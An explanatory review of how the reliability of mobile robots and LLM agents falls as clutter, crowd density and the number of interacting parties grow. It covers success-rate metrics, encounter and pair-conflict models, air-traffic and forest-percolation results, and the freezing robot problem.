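# How agent reliability changes with environmental clutter and the number of interacting parties

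## What do clutter, interacting parties and reliability mean?

A delivery robot on an empty pavement only has to keep off the road, stop at the kerb and reach the door. In a railway station at rush hour, the same robot has to find gaps that people are also trying to use, while suitcases hide half the floor. Similarly, a program that books a flight on a plain web page may struggle when pop-ups cover the page or when it has to pick one tool out of fifty. Researchers in robotics and AI have measured how far performance falls as these obstacles and choices multiply. Their results bear on whether a machine needs more safeguards in denser surroundings.

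### Basic terms

An agent is a robot or software system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. In an LLM agent, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) makes the decisions. The agent acts by operating a computer or calling tools, which are functions such as a web search, a calendar or a payment system. Most LLM agents work in a loop in which the model reasons in text, takes an action, reads the result and starts again. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this loop to a 2023 method called ReAct.

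Clutter is anything in the environment that the task does not need and that the agent must ignore, avoid or work around. A single item of clutter is called a distractor, for example an orange next to the apple that a robot arm should fetch, or an irrelevant tool in a list. Interacting parties are people, robots or software agents whose actions affect the agent's result. A suitcase on a station floor is clutter, while its owner, who may come back for it, is an interacting party.

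Density is the amount of clutter or the number of parties per unit of space, context or task, so a density figure can be interpreted only if its unit is given. Context here means the text in a language model's input when it makes a decision.

A safety margin is extra distance, time, checking or restriction that keeps an error from causing harm. After crashes in Chicago, Serve Robotics changed its software so that its delivery robots slow down near bus shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Margins can also make a crowd look easier to navigate than it is. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed a busy science museum 20 times without a collision, often among about ten people. But its speed was capped at 1 metre per second, and it drove itself only while a supervisor held its handle.

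### What a denser environment changes

Extra people and objects can make the right target harder to find. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) placed up to 12 household objects around the targets of simulated robot arms. Vision-language-action models controlled the arms, turning camera images and written or spoken instructions into movements. Some arms picked up a screwdriver when instructed to fetch a spoon. In the team's tests on a real arm, a single extra object sometimes caused this confusion.

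Higher density also leaves less room to act. In simulations for *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot with about one pedestrian per 120 square metres kept roughly a metre of clearance and hit nobody. At more than about twice that density, its planner could no longer find a path outside the 1.2-metre personal zone around each pedestrian, but the robot kept moving and came closer to people. Collisions began at about the same density.

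Each person who crosses the robot's path also gives it another chance to make a mistake, even if no single crossing is harder than before. How fast the overall chance of a mistake grows depends on whether one encounter affects the next.

Finally, density can change how many people an error hurts without making the task harder. A fault that would only break a drone over a field could injure several spectators over a full stadium, which is why drone rules depend on how many people are below.

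Harder search, less room and more encounters all raise the chance of failure. The number of people within reach changes the cost of a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a standard formula from risk analysis that keeps chance and cost apart:

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity when a violation happens

If a denser setting doubles the probability of failure and triples its severity, risk rises sixfold, but a success rate can reflect only the doubling. An average can also hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes this pattern as common among AI agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

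### How researchers measure density

The usual unit for crowds is people per square metre, and even this depends on where one draws the boundary. *Probabilistic dynamics of small groups in crowd flows* uses the number of people N within a radius R of a walking pair, counting the pair:

density = N / (πR²)

When density is measured within a 2-metre radius, two friends crossing an otherwise empty hall together count as 0.16 people per square metre. Robot simulations tend to average density over the whole scene, where 0.16 is fairly busy. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) treats 0.1 as low density and 0.2 as high. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025) ranges from 0.01 to 1.0, so "dense" there can mean five times as many people per square metre as in the 2026 paper.

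Crowd density also depends on which floor area is counted. Wolfram, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *SNAP*, tested a navigation system for a four-legged robot among 10 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 30 by 30 metre arena, which gives 0.011 to 0.018 people per square metre. But the robot could use only about 60% of the arena, and counting only that part raises the density to between 0.019 and 0.030 people per square metre.

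Even with an agreed unit, scenes of equal density can differ a lot in difficulty. *ACME* (2026), a dataset of robot journeys among people, includes two images with eight detected pedestrians each, but one scene is much harder to cross because more of the pedestrians are close to the robot. Walking speed also affects difficulty. When Wolfram and colleagues kept their crowd at 13 and raised the walking speed from 0.5 to 1.3 metres per second, the robot's success rate fell from 84.4% to 45.2%. They attribute the drop to the robot's small field of view, 5 by 5 metres, which gives it little time to react to a fast walker. In crowd physics, *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes in the Structure and Dynamics* (2023) calls the boundaries between the usual density bands arbitrary and describes crowds by two other quantities, one for how people preserve personal space and one for how they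 anticipate collisions.

The simplest measure of clutter is a count of the objects on a table or items on a screen. *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* lists alternatives, including edge density and "feature congestion", which scores how much colour, brightness, contrast and line direction vary across a view. The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of the decline in reliability. When Rasouli and colleagues plotted success in simulated trials against the number of distractors, it levelled off after about five. When they plotted the same trials against a feature-congestion score that combined the robot's view with a view from above, success generally kept falling, with some flat stretches. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and Semizer, Gopu and Weiss (2026), in *Visual clutter*, compared such scores with human judgements and concluded that both miss part of what makes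 a scene cluttered.

Researchers who study LLM agents count visible tools, injected interruptions or the number of agents in a group, but items that count equally can have very different effects. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a model chose the right tool 94.5% of the time when it saw only that tool. Adding four random tools lowered the figure to 93.5%, while adding four that resembled the right one lowered it to 69.75%. The effects of interruptions vary even more. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exposed computer-use agents to 42 kinds of interface disturbance. A greyscale blur barely affected their success rate, while an incoming phone call reduced it to zero.

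Pedestrians, pop-ups and spare tools therefore have no common unit, and even one more item of the same kind can leave an agent's performance almost unchanged or reduce it to almost nothing. Researchers can still compare the shape of a decline across fields, and its size relative to the same agent's performance in a sparse setting.

### How reliability figures mislead

The success rate is the share of attempts in which an agent completes its task. Reliability is broader and covers how consistently an agent succeeds, without causing harm, over repeated attempts and varied conditions. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety. They found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability across 15 models released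 over about two years.

They measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when the researchers reordered data fields or changed date formats. Those changes alter the form of the environment without adding anything to it, so the high scores don't show the effect of clutter.

A decline in success can be accurately described in at least three ways. If an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts in a quiet setting and 60% in a busy one, its success rate has dropped by 20 percentage points. That is a relative drop of 25%, because 20 is a quarter of 80, and the failure rate has doubled from 20% to 40%.

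These figures can rank agents in opposite orders. In tests by Wu and colleagues, interface disturbances lowered the success rate of an agent called Self-Operating Computer from 85.6% to 71.4%, and that of another called WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost a similar number of percentage points (14 and 13), but WebVoyager looks far more fragile by relative drop, at 42.9% against 16.6%. Self-Operating Computer looks more fragile by failure ratio, because its failures doubled while WebVoyager's, already high, rose by only about a fifth. When success rates are high, the failure ratio is usually more useful because it tracks how many mistakes someone has to correct. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, reports an "8.8% decline" when instructions become messier, from 96.9% to 88.1%. That decline is in percentage points, and failures almost quadrupled.

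The number of attempts matters as much. Wu and colleagues score agents by Pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that an agent succeeds on every repeat of a task. With three independent attempts and a 60% chance of success on each, an agent scores 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, under the first rule and 0.6³, or about 22%, under the second. The table applies both rules to the fall from 80% to 60%, again for independent attempts.

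| Scoring rule | Quiet setting | Busy setting | Points lost | Relative drop | Failures multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% | 2 |
| At least one of three | 99.2% | 93.6% | 5.6 | 6% | 8 |
| All three | 51.2% | 21.6% | 29.6 | 58% | 1.6 |

In practice, an agent's repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent. An agent that always solves the same 60% of its tasks and never solves the rest would score 60% under every rule in the table. Actual agents fall between this case and full independence. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 (since overtaken by stronger models) succeeded in 70.2% of single runs and solved 61.2% of tasks three times out of three. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been about 35%. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at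 least once in ten tries, but only about 36% all ten times. Succeeding at least once may be good enough for an assistant whose user checks the work and can ask again, but not for a robot in a crowd, because trying again doesn't undo a collision.

### Density and difficulty

Denser test settings are often harder for other reasons too. For example, the trips may be longer. Wolfram and colleagues' robot reached its goal in 91.8% of runs among 10 pedestrians when the goal was at most 10 metres away, but in only 82.0% when the goal was up to 30 metres away. On the short trips, success fell to a similar level, 81.8%, when there were 20 pedestrians. The terrain also differed between the short and long tests, so distance may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a study compared short trips among few pedestrians with long trips among many, any effect of distance would be wrongly attributed to crowding.

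Clutter may make the input longer. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. An agent may do worse with 58 tools because it has more to choose from or because the input is longer. Length alone can lower success, and Albayaydh and colleagues cite work in which web agents fell from 40–50% success to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history. One way to separate these effects would be to pad the version with few tools with neutral text until both inputs are equally long.

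Group tests inherently have this problem. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each LLM agent an equal share of the data and let the total grow with the group, from 2 agents to 100. They therefore also gave the complete input to a single agent. The coordination cost is how much worse the group performs than that agent because the task is split among agents that must communicate.

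The effect of unfamiliarity is harder to remove. ViPlanner, a navigation system trained in static scenes, fell from 80.4% to 58.0% when Wolfram and colleagues added 16 pedestrians. Their own system was trained among pedestrians. With the same front-only view as ViPlanner and the same pedestrians added, it fell from 89.2% to 76.2%, about half the relative drop. The two systems also differ in design, but some of the apparent effect of density may come from a lack of training among pedestrians.

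The cleanest comparison keeps the agent and the task fixed and varies only density. Wolfram and colleagues did this in their 30-metre arena, using the same range of trip lengths and walking speeds throughout. Success was 82.0% with 10 pedestrians, 80.4% with 13 and 73.2% with 16. With 500 runs per figure, the uncertainty is three or four points either way, so the drop from 10 to 13 pedestrians could be chance, but the drop from 10 to 16 probably is not. Wu and colleagues built pairs of clean and disturbed tasks with the same instruction, goal and test of success, and had people try a sample of the disturbed versions to check that they were still possible. *PopNavShift* (2026) replays 312 encounters with identical geometry and starting positions while changing how the simulated pedestrians behave, a method that also works for changing the number of pedestrians.

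An experiment that must vary several things can vary them separately, as *ToolMATH* (2026) does with the number of distractor tools, their similarity to the right tool and the number of reasoning steps in the problem. Adding reasoning steps lowered performance the most, and similar distractors lowered it further, especially on the longer problems.

Keeping the tasks fixed also allows a more precise comparison, because each task serves as its own control. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop without changing the tasks. Claude's success rate per run fell from 70.2% to 67.5%. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell further, from 61.2% to 55.7%, a net loss of 20 tasks.

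## How fast should failures grow with density?

A few simple models help interpret the results of an experiment that varies only density. If each extra pedestrian adds the same small risk, each one lowers the success rate by the same proportion. If every party can get in the way of every other, conflicts grow much faster than the number of parties. If an agent needs a gap to pass through, it may do well up to some density and fail in almost every case above it. Real agents rarely match any of these models exactly, but the way they deviate often suggests why they fail.

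### Independent encounters

Suppose a robot passes n people on a trip, and each of them has the same chance p of causing a failure, whatever happened with the others. The robot gets past one person with probability 1 − p and past all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one failure on a trip is about 10% for 10 encounters, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. The curve is almost straight at first, then bends as more trips have several failures, because each of those trips counts only once. The average number of failures per trip grows in proportion to the number of encounters. It reaches one at 100 encounters, although 37% of those trips have no failures.

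The number of encounters depends on crowd density and the distance the robot travels. A robot that travels 100 metres and has to deal with everyone within a metre of its path covers a strip of 200 square metres. If people stand still at a density of 0.05 per square metre, it meets 10 of them, and at 0.5 per square metre it meets 100. In this model, doubling either the density or the distance doubles the encounters and squares the chance of success.

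Evidence about task length therefore bears on density too, at least where extra steps resemble extra encounters. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. (If the risk of failure is 1% per encounter, the half-life is 69 encounters.) Ord called the evidence merely suggestive and offered the model as a baseline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports this kind of geometric decline across 10,664 runs. How steeply success declined depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. Among three families of step-by-step tasks, the decline was steepest where a single wrong edit early in the task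 spoils every later step.

Averaging across trips can hide this curve. Suppose half of a robot's trips go through easy crowds, where p is 0.1%, and half through difficult ones, where p is 5%. After 50 encounters, 95% of the easy trips and 8% of the difficult ones are still free of failure, or 51% overall. After 100 encounters, the figures are 90% and under 1%, or 46% overall. The overall success rate falls by about half over the first 50 encounters, but by only about 5 percentage points over the next 50. The robot seems to get safer because most of the difficult trips have already failed, even though the risk per encounter stays constant within each trip.

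In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) found this problem in research on AI agents. Several analysts, including Ord, had concluded from success rates across tasks of different lengths that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao proved that a mixture of easy and difficult tasks can produce the same kind of success-rate curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

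Running every task twice helps to distinguish these cases. In the example above, two attempts at the same 50-encounter trip both succeed 46% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt at 100 encounters. These rates match for any mixture of easy and difficult trips, as long as the risk within each trip stays constant. If the risk rises during a trip, the success rate of a single attempt falls to the rate for two 50-encounter attempts before it reaches 100 encounters.

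Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. No model showed clear evidence of falling risk. One release of the data pointed to rising risk for five leading models, while in another the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao adds that rising risk is not the only explanation, since human time may be a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Researchers who study crowds could run the same check by sending a robot through each recorded scene more than once.

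### Conflicts between pairs

The analysis so far covers a single agent moving through a crowd. The problem is larger in a warehouse full of robots, because any two of them might collide. With n robots there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each robot can meet n − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. The table assumes that each pair has a 0.1% chance of conflict, independent of the other pairs.

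| Parties | Pairs | Average number of conflicts | Chance of at least one conflict | Chance that a given party has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.045 | 4% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 190 | 0.19 | 17% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.2 | 71% | 4.8% |

From the first row to the last, the number of robots grows fivefold and the number of pairs 27-fold, but each robot's own risk grows only about fivefold. A 51st robot adds 50 possible conflicts to the warehouse but only one to each robot already there. That's why the operator's workload grows with the square of the number of robots, while the owner of one robot sees a roughly proportional increase. When software agents all have to message one another, the number of channels grows the same way as the number of robot pairs.

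The square law also assumes that the space stays the same size, so adding robots makes it more crowded. If the warehouse doubles its floor area along with its robots, each robot has as many neighbours as before, and total conflicts only double.

Air traffic is a natural place to test this, because controllers have to resolve conflicts between pairs of aircraft. Gurtner, Bongiorno and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management*, simulated the airspace that controllers in Rome manage, which covers most of central Italy and had about 1,800 flights on the day they modelled. Whenever two aircraft were due to come within 5 nautical miles of each other, a simulated controller rerouted one of them or changed its altitude. The researchers used the number of these actions as their measure of complexity and fitted it to the number of flights N:

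controller actions = b × Nᵃ

In a simulation with no limit on the traffic in each sector (a block of airspace), the exponent a was 2.0, as pair counting predicts. This is a fairly easy test, because there was no limit to spread the flights out over the day.

With sector limits, the exponent rose to 2.4 when the researchers severely restricted three central sectors and to 2.75 when they restricted all sectors equally. Doubling the number of flights then multiplies the controller's actions by about 5.3 or 6.7 instead of 4. For the same number of flights, though, limits usually meant fewer actions, because they spread flights through the day. Conflicts depend on how many flights are in the air together, while N is the total for the day. The researchers raised N by loosening the limits, which also put more flights in the air at the same time, so actions increased more steeply with N.

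Route layout also matters. When Gurtner and colleagues replaced routes that bend at fixed navigation points with nearly straight ones, the controller's actions fell by more than half at almost the same traffic density. Fewer aircraft passed through the same junctions. Conflicts still grew with the square of the number of flights, but each pair of flights was less likely to conflict. The remaining conflicts were scattered over a wider area, which might make them harder for a human controller to spot.

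Spreading traffic out doesn't always help, though. Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, calculated upper limits on conflicts in a hexagonal block of airspace with 15-nautical-mile sides. Aircraft could enter and leave at three points or at seven. In light traffic, three entry points gave a lower chance of conflict because fewer routes crossed. In heavy traffic, seven did better because, with only three, each stream neared capacity and aircraft within it began to conflict.

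The best layout in heavy traffic lay between the two. With direct routes, the lowest conflict rate came from sending most aircraft through the three main entry points and a few through the others. When all routes passed through a central point, it came from spreading the traffic much more. The calculation treats streams from different entry points as independent, and one of its approximations overestimated conflicts by up to about 24% compared with the authors' simulations. But the basic trade-off doesn't depend on precise figures. Extra routes reduce crowding within each stream but add crossings between streams, and the amount of traffic determines which effect matters more.

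### When there is no way through

In both models above, an agent could always get through with enough luck or skill, but a dense enough environment may have no safe route at all. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012) proved in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* that this can happen suddenly. They modeled a bird flying through an endless flat forest of randomly placed round trees. In their main example, the bird flies forward at a constant speed and can move sideways only up to a maximum speed.

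They proved that there is a critical speed. Above it, the bird will eventually hit a tree with probability 1, even if it has a perfect map of the forest and the best possible planner. Below it, at least one endless path without a collision exists, again with probability 1. (In extreme cases the critical speed may be zero or infinite.)

The proof has two steps. First, if a forest is ergodic, which roughly means that its distant parts are almost independent of each other, any property that doesn't change when the whole forest is shifted sideways has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The existence of an endless path somewhere in the forest is such a property. Second, a slower bird can follow any path that a faster one can fly, so the probability that an endless path exists never rises with speed. It therefore has to drop from 1 to 0 at a single speed.

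Karaman and Frazzoli used percolation theory, the study of when random gaps join up into a route, to estimate where the drop occurs. A simple example is an endless grid of streets in which each block is open or closed at random. A driver can explore only a small neighbourhood if few blocks are open, but can go on for ever if most are. The change is abrupt and comes when exactly half the blocks are open. At 49% there is certainly no endless route anywhere, and at 51% there certainly is one.

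In the forest, the blocked area around each tree is larger than its trunk because it includes a wedge of positions in front of the trunk from which the bird can no longer turn away in time. The wedge gets longer as the bird speeds up. Where the wedges of two trees overlap, they can also block positions from which the bird could have avoided either tree alone. Once no open positions remain, every path ends in a collision.

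Speed and density therefore have much the same effect. In Karaman and Frazzoli's bounds for fast flight, doubling the number of trees roughly halves the permitted speed. The bounds are wide. For one tree of 1-metre radius per 100 square metres, they guarantee an endless path at forward speeds up to about 14 times the bird's top sideways speed, and rule one out above about 440 times. In Karaman and Frazzoli's simulations of forests of about 50,000 trees each, the blocked areas grew abruptly as speed approached the critical value, and this change seemed sharper in larger forests. A robot in a small room may therefore show a gradual decline where the theory predicts a sudden one.

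Some of the theorem's assumptions make the bird's task easier, and others make it harder. The bird knows where every tree is, and the trees stand still, but unlike a ground robot, it can't slow down or stop. (When a robot stops because its planner finds no safe way through a crowd, roboticists call it the freezing robot problem.) The theorem also assumes that the forest is statistically similar throughout. Karaman and Frazzoli give a counterexample in which a weighted coin flip determines whether the whole forest is sparse or dense, so the chance of an endless path is the chance of getting the sparse forest. Similarly, a robot's average reliability across many test sites could decline smoothly even if there is a sharp threshold at each site.

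The word "endless" also matters, because no real journey is. Above their upper bound on the critical speed, Karaman and Frazzoli proved that the chance of surviving for a given time falls at least exponentially with that time. A short flight may still succeed. Varshney (2026), in *Limit Theorems and Optimal Policies for Flock Flight through Poisson Forests*, worked out what this means for a belt of forest with a fixed depth L. If ζ is the number of trees per square metre, and R is the sum of the tree's radius, the bird's radius and a safety clearance, then

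chance that a straight lane is clear = e^(−ζ(2RL + πR²))

With one tree per 100 square metres and R equal to 1 metre, 13% of straight lanes through 100 metres of forest are clear. The share falls to 1.8% through 200 metres and to about one lane in 23,000 through 500 metres. Doubling the number of trees in the 100-metre belt lowers the share of clear lanes to 1.7%, which is 13% squared. This is the independent-encounter formula with trees in place of people. A wide enough belt will have some open lanes even at speeds that make endless flight impossible.

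Varshney mainly studies how many birds can cross per minute. The birds follow a fixed grid of possible lanes and must keep a minimum time gap between them. The limit is the number of separate open routes divided by that gap, so two routes and a five-second gap allow 24 birds a minute. If more arrive, the extra birds wait outside. The number of separate routes depends on the tightest bottleneck, which cannot be inferred from the average density of trees.

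Varshney also found a threshold in tree density. When birds can switch lanes and the forest is both very deep and very wide, traffic per metre of width stays above zero up to a critical density and is zero beyond it. But if the width is fixed, even a sparse forest blocks every lane once it is deep enough. These results hold for birds that keep to the grid, and birds that could fly anywhere might do better. Whether an agent can get through a given density therefore depends on its speed, how far it has to go and how much room it has to go around.

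### Why real agents depart from these curves

Errors often have a common cause, which makes trips with failures rarer but much worse. Suppose each trip has 100 encounters, with an average failure risk of 1% per encounter. If failures are independent, about 63% of trips include at least one. If they all come from a badly calibrated camera that ruins every encounter on one trip in a hundred and none on the others, the average number of failures is the same, but only 1% of trips include any.

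One error can also lead to another. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by LLM agents in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Some of the clustering may come from difficult tasks, in which many steps go wrong for the same reason.

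*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looks more directly for failures in which early errors seemed to cause later ones. It estimates that these made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which are three sets of agent tasks. The estimates come from reading the runs by hand, and the paper cautions that judging single steps on such tasks is subjective.

A robot whose first error is a collision has already failed, so what happens afterward hardly changes the curve. An LLM agent can often recover from an error, in which case the formula (1 − p)ⁿ may be far too pessimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model, using assumed rather than measured rates. At each step, the agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the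 agent never corrects its errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error. In the runs Rahman and colleagues examined, software agents often recovered because feedback from their environment revealed errors they had missed. Computer-use agents more often noticed an error but stayed stuck.

Agents and the people around them also adapt as density changes, so the risk per encounter, p, does not stay fixed. Suppose a robot has 10 encounters, each with a 1% risk of failure, and that every doubling of density doubles both the number of encounters and the risk of each one, because there is less room to pass. Its chance of at least one failure goes from 10% to 33% and then to 80%. If the risk stayed at 1%, the chance would go from 10% to 18% and then to 33%. When the risk doubles too, the average number of failures grows with the square of density,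 even though only one robot is moving and the calculation doesn't count pairs. Squared growth is therefore weak evidence about its cause. If the robot instead slows down enough to halve its risk per encounter each time density doubles, its average number of failures stays the same.

When drones steer to avoid each other, the number of encounters can grow faster than density. *Network Traffic Dynamics in Urban Low-Altitude Air Transport* (2026) describes simulated drones that steer away from any neighbour they detect. With 121 drones in the airspace, the average distance to the nearest neighbour had shrunk to about the detection range. As spacing tightened, the drones deviated more and flew longer paths. A longer path means more time among other drones, and so more encounters. The simulation covers one avoidance method, and the paper leaves open whether others behave the same way.

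Cooperation can keep frequent conflicts from becoming failures. Hand, Mao and Feron (2010), in *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes*, studied two endless streams of aircraft that cross at the same altitude. Each aircraft that arrives makes the smallest single sideways shift that avoids everyone already in the area, and then holds its course. One might expect a domino effect, in which every manoeuvre forces another. But the authors proved that the shifts never exceed a fixed limit, because later aircraft can use the corridors that earlier ones have opened. For narrow streams that meet at an angle θ and must stay a distance d apart, the largest shift is

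d / |sin(θ/2)|

When d is 5 nautical miles, the limit is about 7 nautical miles for streams that cross at right angles and 19 for streams that meet at 30 degrees. The limits are larger when aircraft enter at random positions across a wide stream. The result also depends on every aircraft knowing where the others are, flying at the same constant speed and obeying the same rule, none of which is guaranteed in a pedestrian crowd.

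Finally, curves are hard to interpret near the ends of the scale. With a risk of 1% per encounter, the first 100 encounters lower the success rate by 63 percentage points, but going from 300 to 400 encounters lowers it by only three points, from 4.9% to 1.8%. An agent that already fails nearly always can look insensitive to density, even though each extra encounter is as dangerous as the first. The relative drop is 63% in both cases, so it avoids this problem in principle, but measuring it takes very many runs when the success rate is near zero.

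Some failures have nothing to do with density, which makes it hard to interpret the success rates of Wolfram and colleagues' robot in the 30-metre arena (82.0%, 80.4% and 73.2% with 10, 13 and 16 pedestrians). If pedestrians caused every failure and each added the same risk, the 82.0% rate with 10 pedestrians would imply 77% with 13 and 73% with 16, which is close to the results. If the average number of failures grew with the square of the number of pedestrians, the predicted rates would be 72% and 60%, well below the results.

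But a version of the robot with a front-only view failed in about one run in ten with no pedestrians. If the same were true here, a steady risk per pedestrian would give 80% and 78%, and the square law would give 77% and 71%. Each measured figure is uncertain by three or four points, so neither prediction is clearly wrong. Without a measurement in the empty arena, results at three densities can't show whether the risk grows in proportion to the crowd or with its square.

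## At what crowd density do mobile robots fail?

Mobile robots start to fail at anywhere from 0.016 to about 0.8 people per square metre, a 50-fold range, depending on the experiment. The experiments differ in the robot, the length of the trip, what counts as failure and whether people make way. Unlike the trees in Karaman and Frazzoli's forest, pedestrians can step aside, and a robot that takes this into account can cross crowds that would otherwise seem to leave it no path.

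### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd usually plans in a short loop. It estimates where everyone is, predicts where they will go over the next few seconds, picks the path with the lowest cost, takes one step and starts again. The cost of a path combines its length with a penalty for likely collisions. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains how this loop can stop a robot even when there is a way through:

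1. The planner predicts each pedestrian separately, for example by assuming that everyone keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction, with some random variation.
2. It has no measurements of the future, so its uncertainty about each pedestrian grows the further it looks ahead.
3. In a dense crowd, the regions where pedestrians might be spread until they cover all the free space in front of the robot.
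4. Every path forward now looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a long detour.

For a rough estimate, suppose each region is a randomly placed circle whose radius grows by half a metre per second. At 0.1 people per square metre, the circles cover about 8% of the floor one second ahead and 72% four seconds ahead. At 0.5 people per square metre, they cover 32% after one second and 99.8% after four.

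The distance a robot must keep from people has a similar effect. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot facing a row of people standing still. If neighbours in the row are closer together than twice the robot's required clearance, the planner rejects every gap. For example, a robot that must stay half a metre from everyone will not pass between people standing less than a metre apart. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues count a robot as frozen if it stops or if it swings back and forth without making progress.

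### Why better prediction is not enough

Predicting pedestrians more accurately would shrink the regions, but Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that this can't solve the problem in general. Trautman's thesis contains the full argument.

Better prediction raises the crowd density at which a robot freezes, but it can't prevent freezing at every density. Even if the planner knew exactly where every pedestrian would walk, their paths would be fixed and the robot would have to fit into the remaining space. Each additional pedestrian in the same area takes up some of that space, so with enough pedestrians there is no free path left. Uncertain predictions leave even less space, because the planner has to avoid everywhere each pedestrian might walk.

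Mobile robots can fail in sparse crowds too. If a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of their current course has no gap for the robot to pass through. The robot goes all the way around them, although they would have parted to let it through.

"Perfect" prediction here means predicting where people would go if the robot had no influence on them. A forecast that included their reactions to the robot would show the line opening. So the argument applies to planners that predict people's movements independently of the robot, and it doesn't establish the density at which they fail. It also assumes that the robot must find a path within its planning period, whereas a robot with more time could wait for the crowd to thin.

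Trautman and Krause's remedy was to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths together. The model starts with how plausible each path is on its own. It then multiplies in a factor for every pair of parties at every time step:

factor = 1 − α e^(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two parties, h sets how far apart they tend to stay, and α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.87 when they are 2h apart. This makes combinations of paths that bring two parties very close improbable. In many of the combinations that remain likely, everyone bends their path a little. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

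In the joint model, the robot predicts some cooperation at first. If a person keeps coming, the measurements outweigh that prediction and the robot goes around. Trautman rejected a simpler model in which people always give way to the robot, because it could make the robot aggressive and dangerous.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues developed an approach that doesn't rely on pedestrians cooperating. Their robot identifies pedestrians moving into its path, predicts the area they will soon occupy and turns away before it gets stuck. They report over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenes. But they accept that past a certain density, a robot can't easily avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate, which agrees with Trautman and Krause.

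### The Caltech cafeteria experiment

The founding field experiment took place in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs from about three months of testing. A wheeled robot had to cross six metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Signs warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Ceiling cameras tracked the diners, and the robot planned around the five it was most likely to hit.

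An operator walked near the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. Any run with such a stop counted as "unsafe", so the unsafe runs are those in which the operator expected a collision.

Three of the planners could steer freely. The non-cooperative planner predicted each diner's path in some detail, including which food counter the diner was probably heading for, but ignored how diners react to the robot. The basic cooperative planner modelled how people and the robot make room for each other, but used simpler predictions of where each person was going. The full cooperative planner combined the detailed predictions with the cooperation model. The table shows unsafe runs by average crowd density during the run, and the boundaries between density ranges are approximate.

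| People per square metre | Non-cooperative | Basic cooperative | Full cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 5 of 30 (17%) | 2 of 44 (5%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| 0.3 to 0.55 | 24 of 38 (63%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | 36 of 42 (86%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
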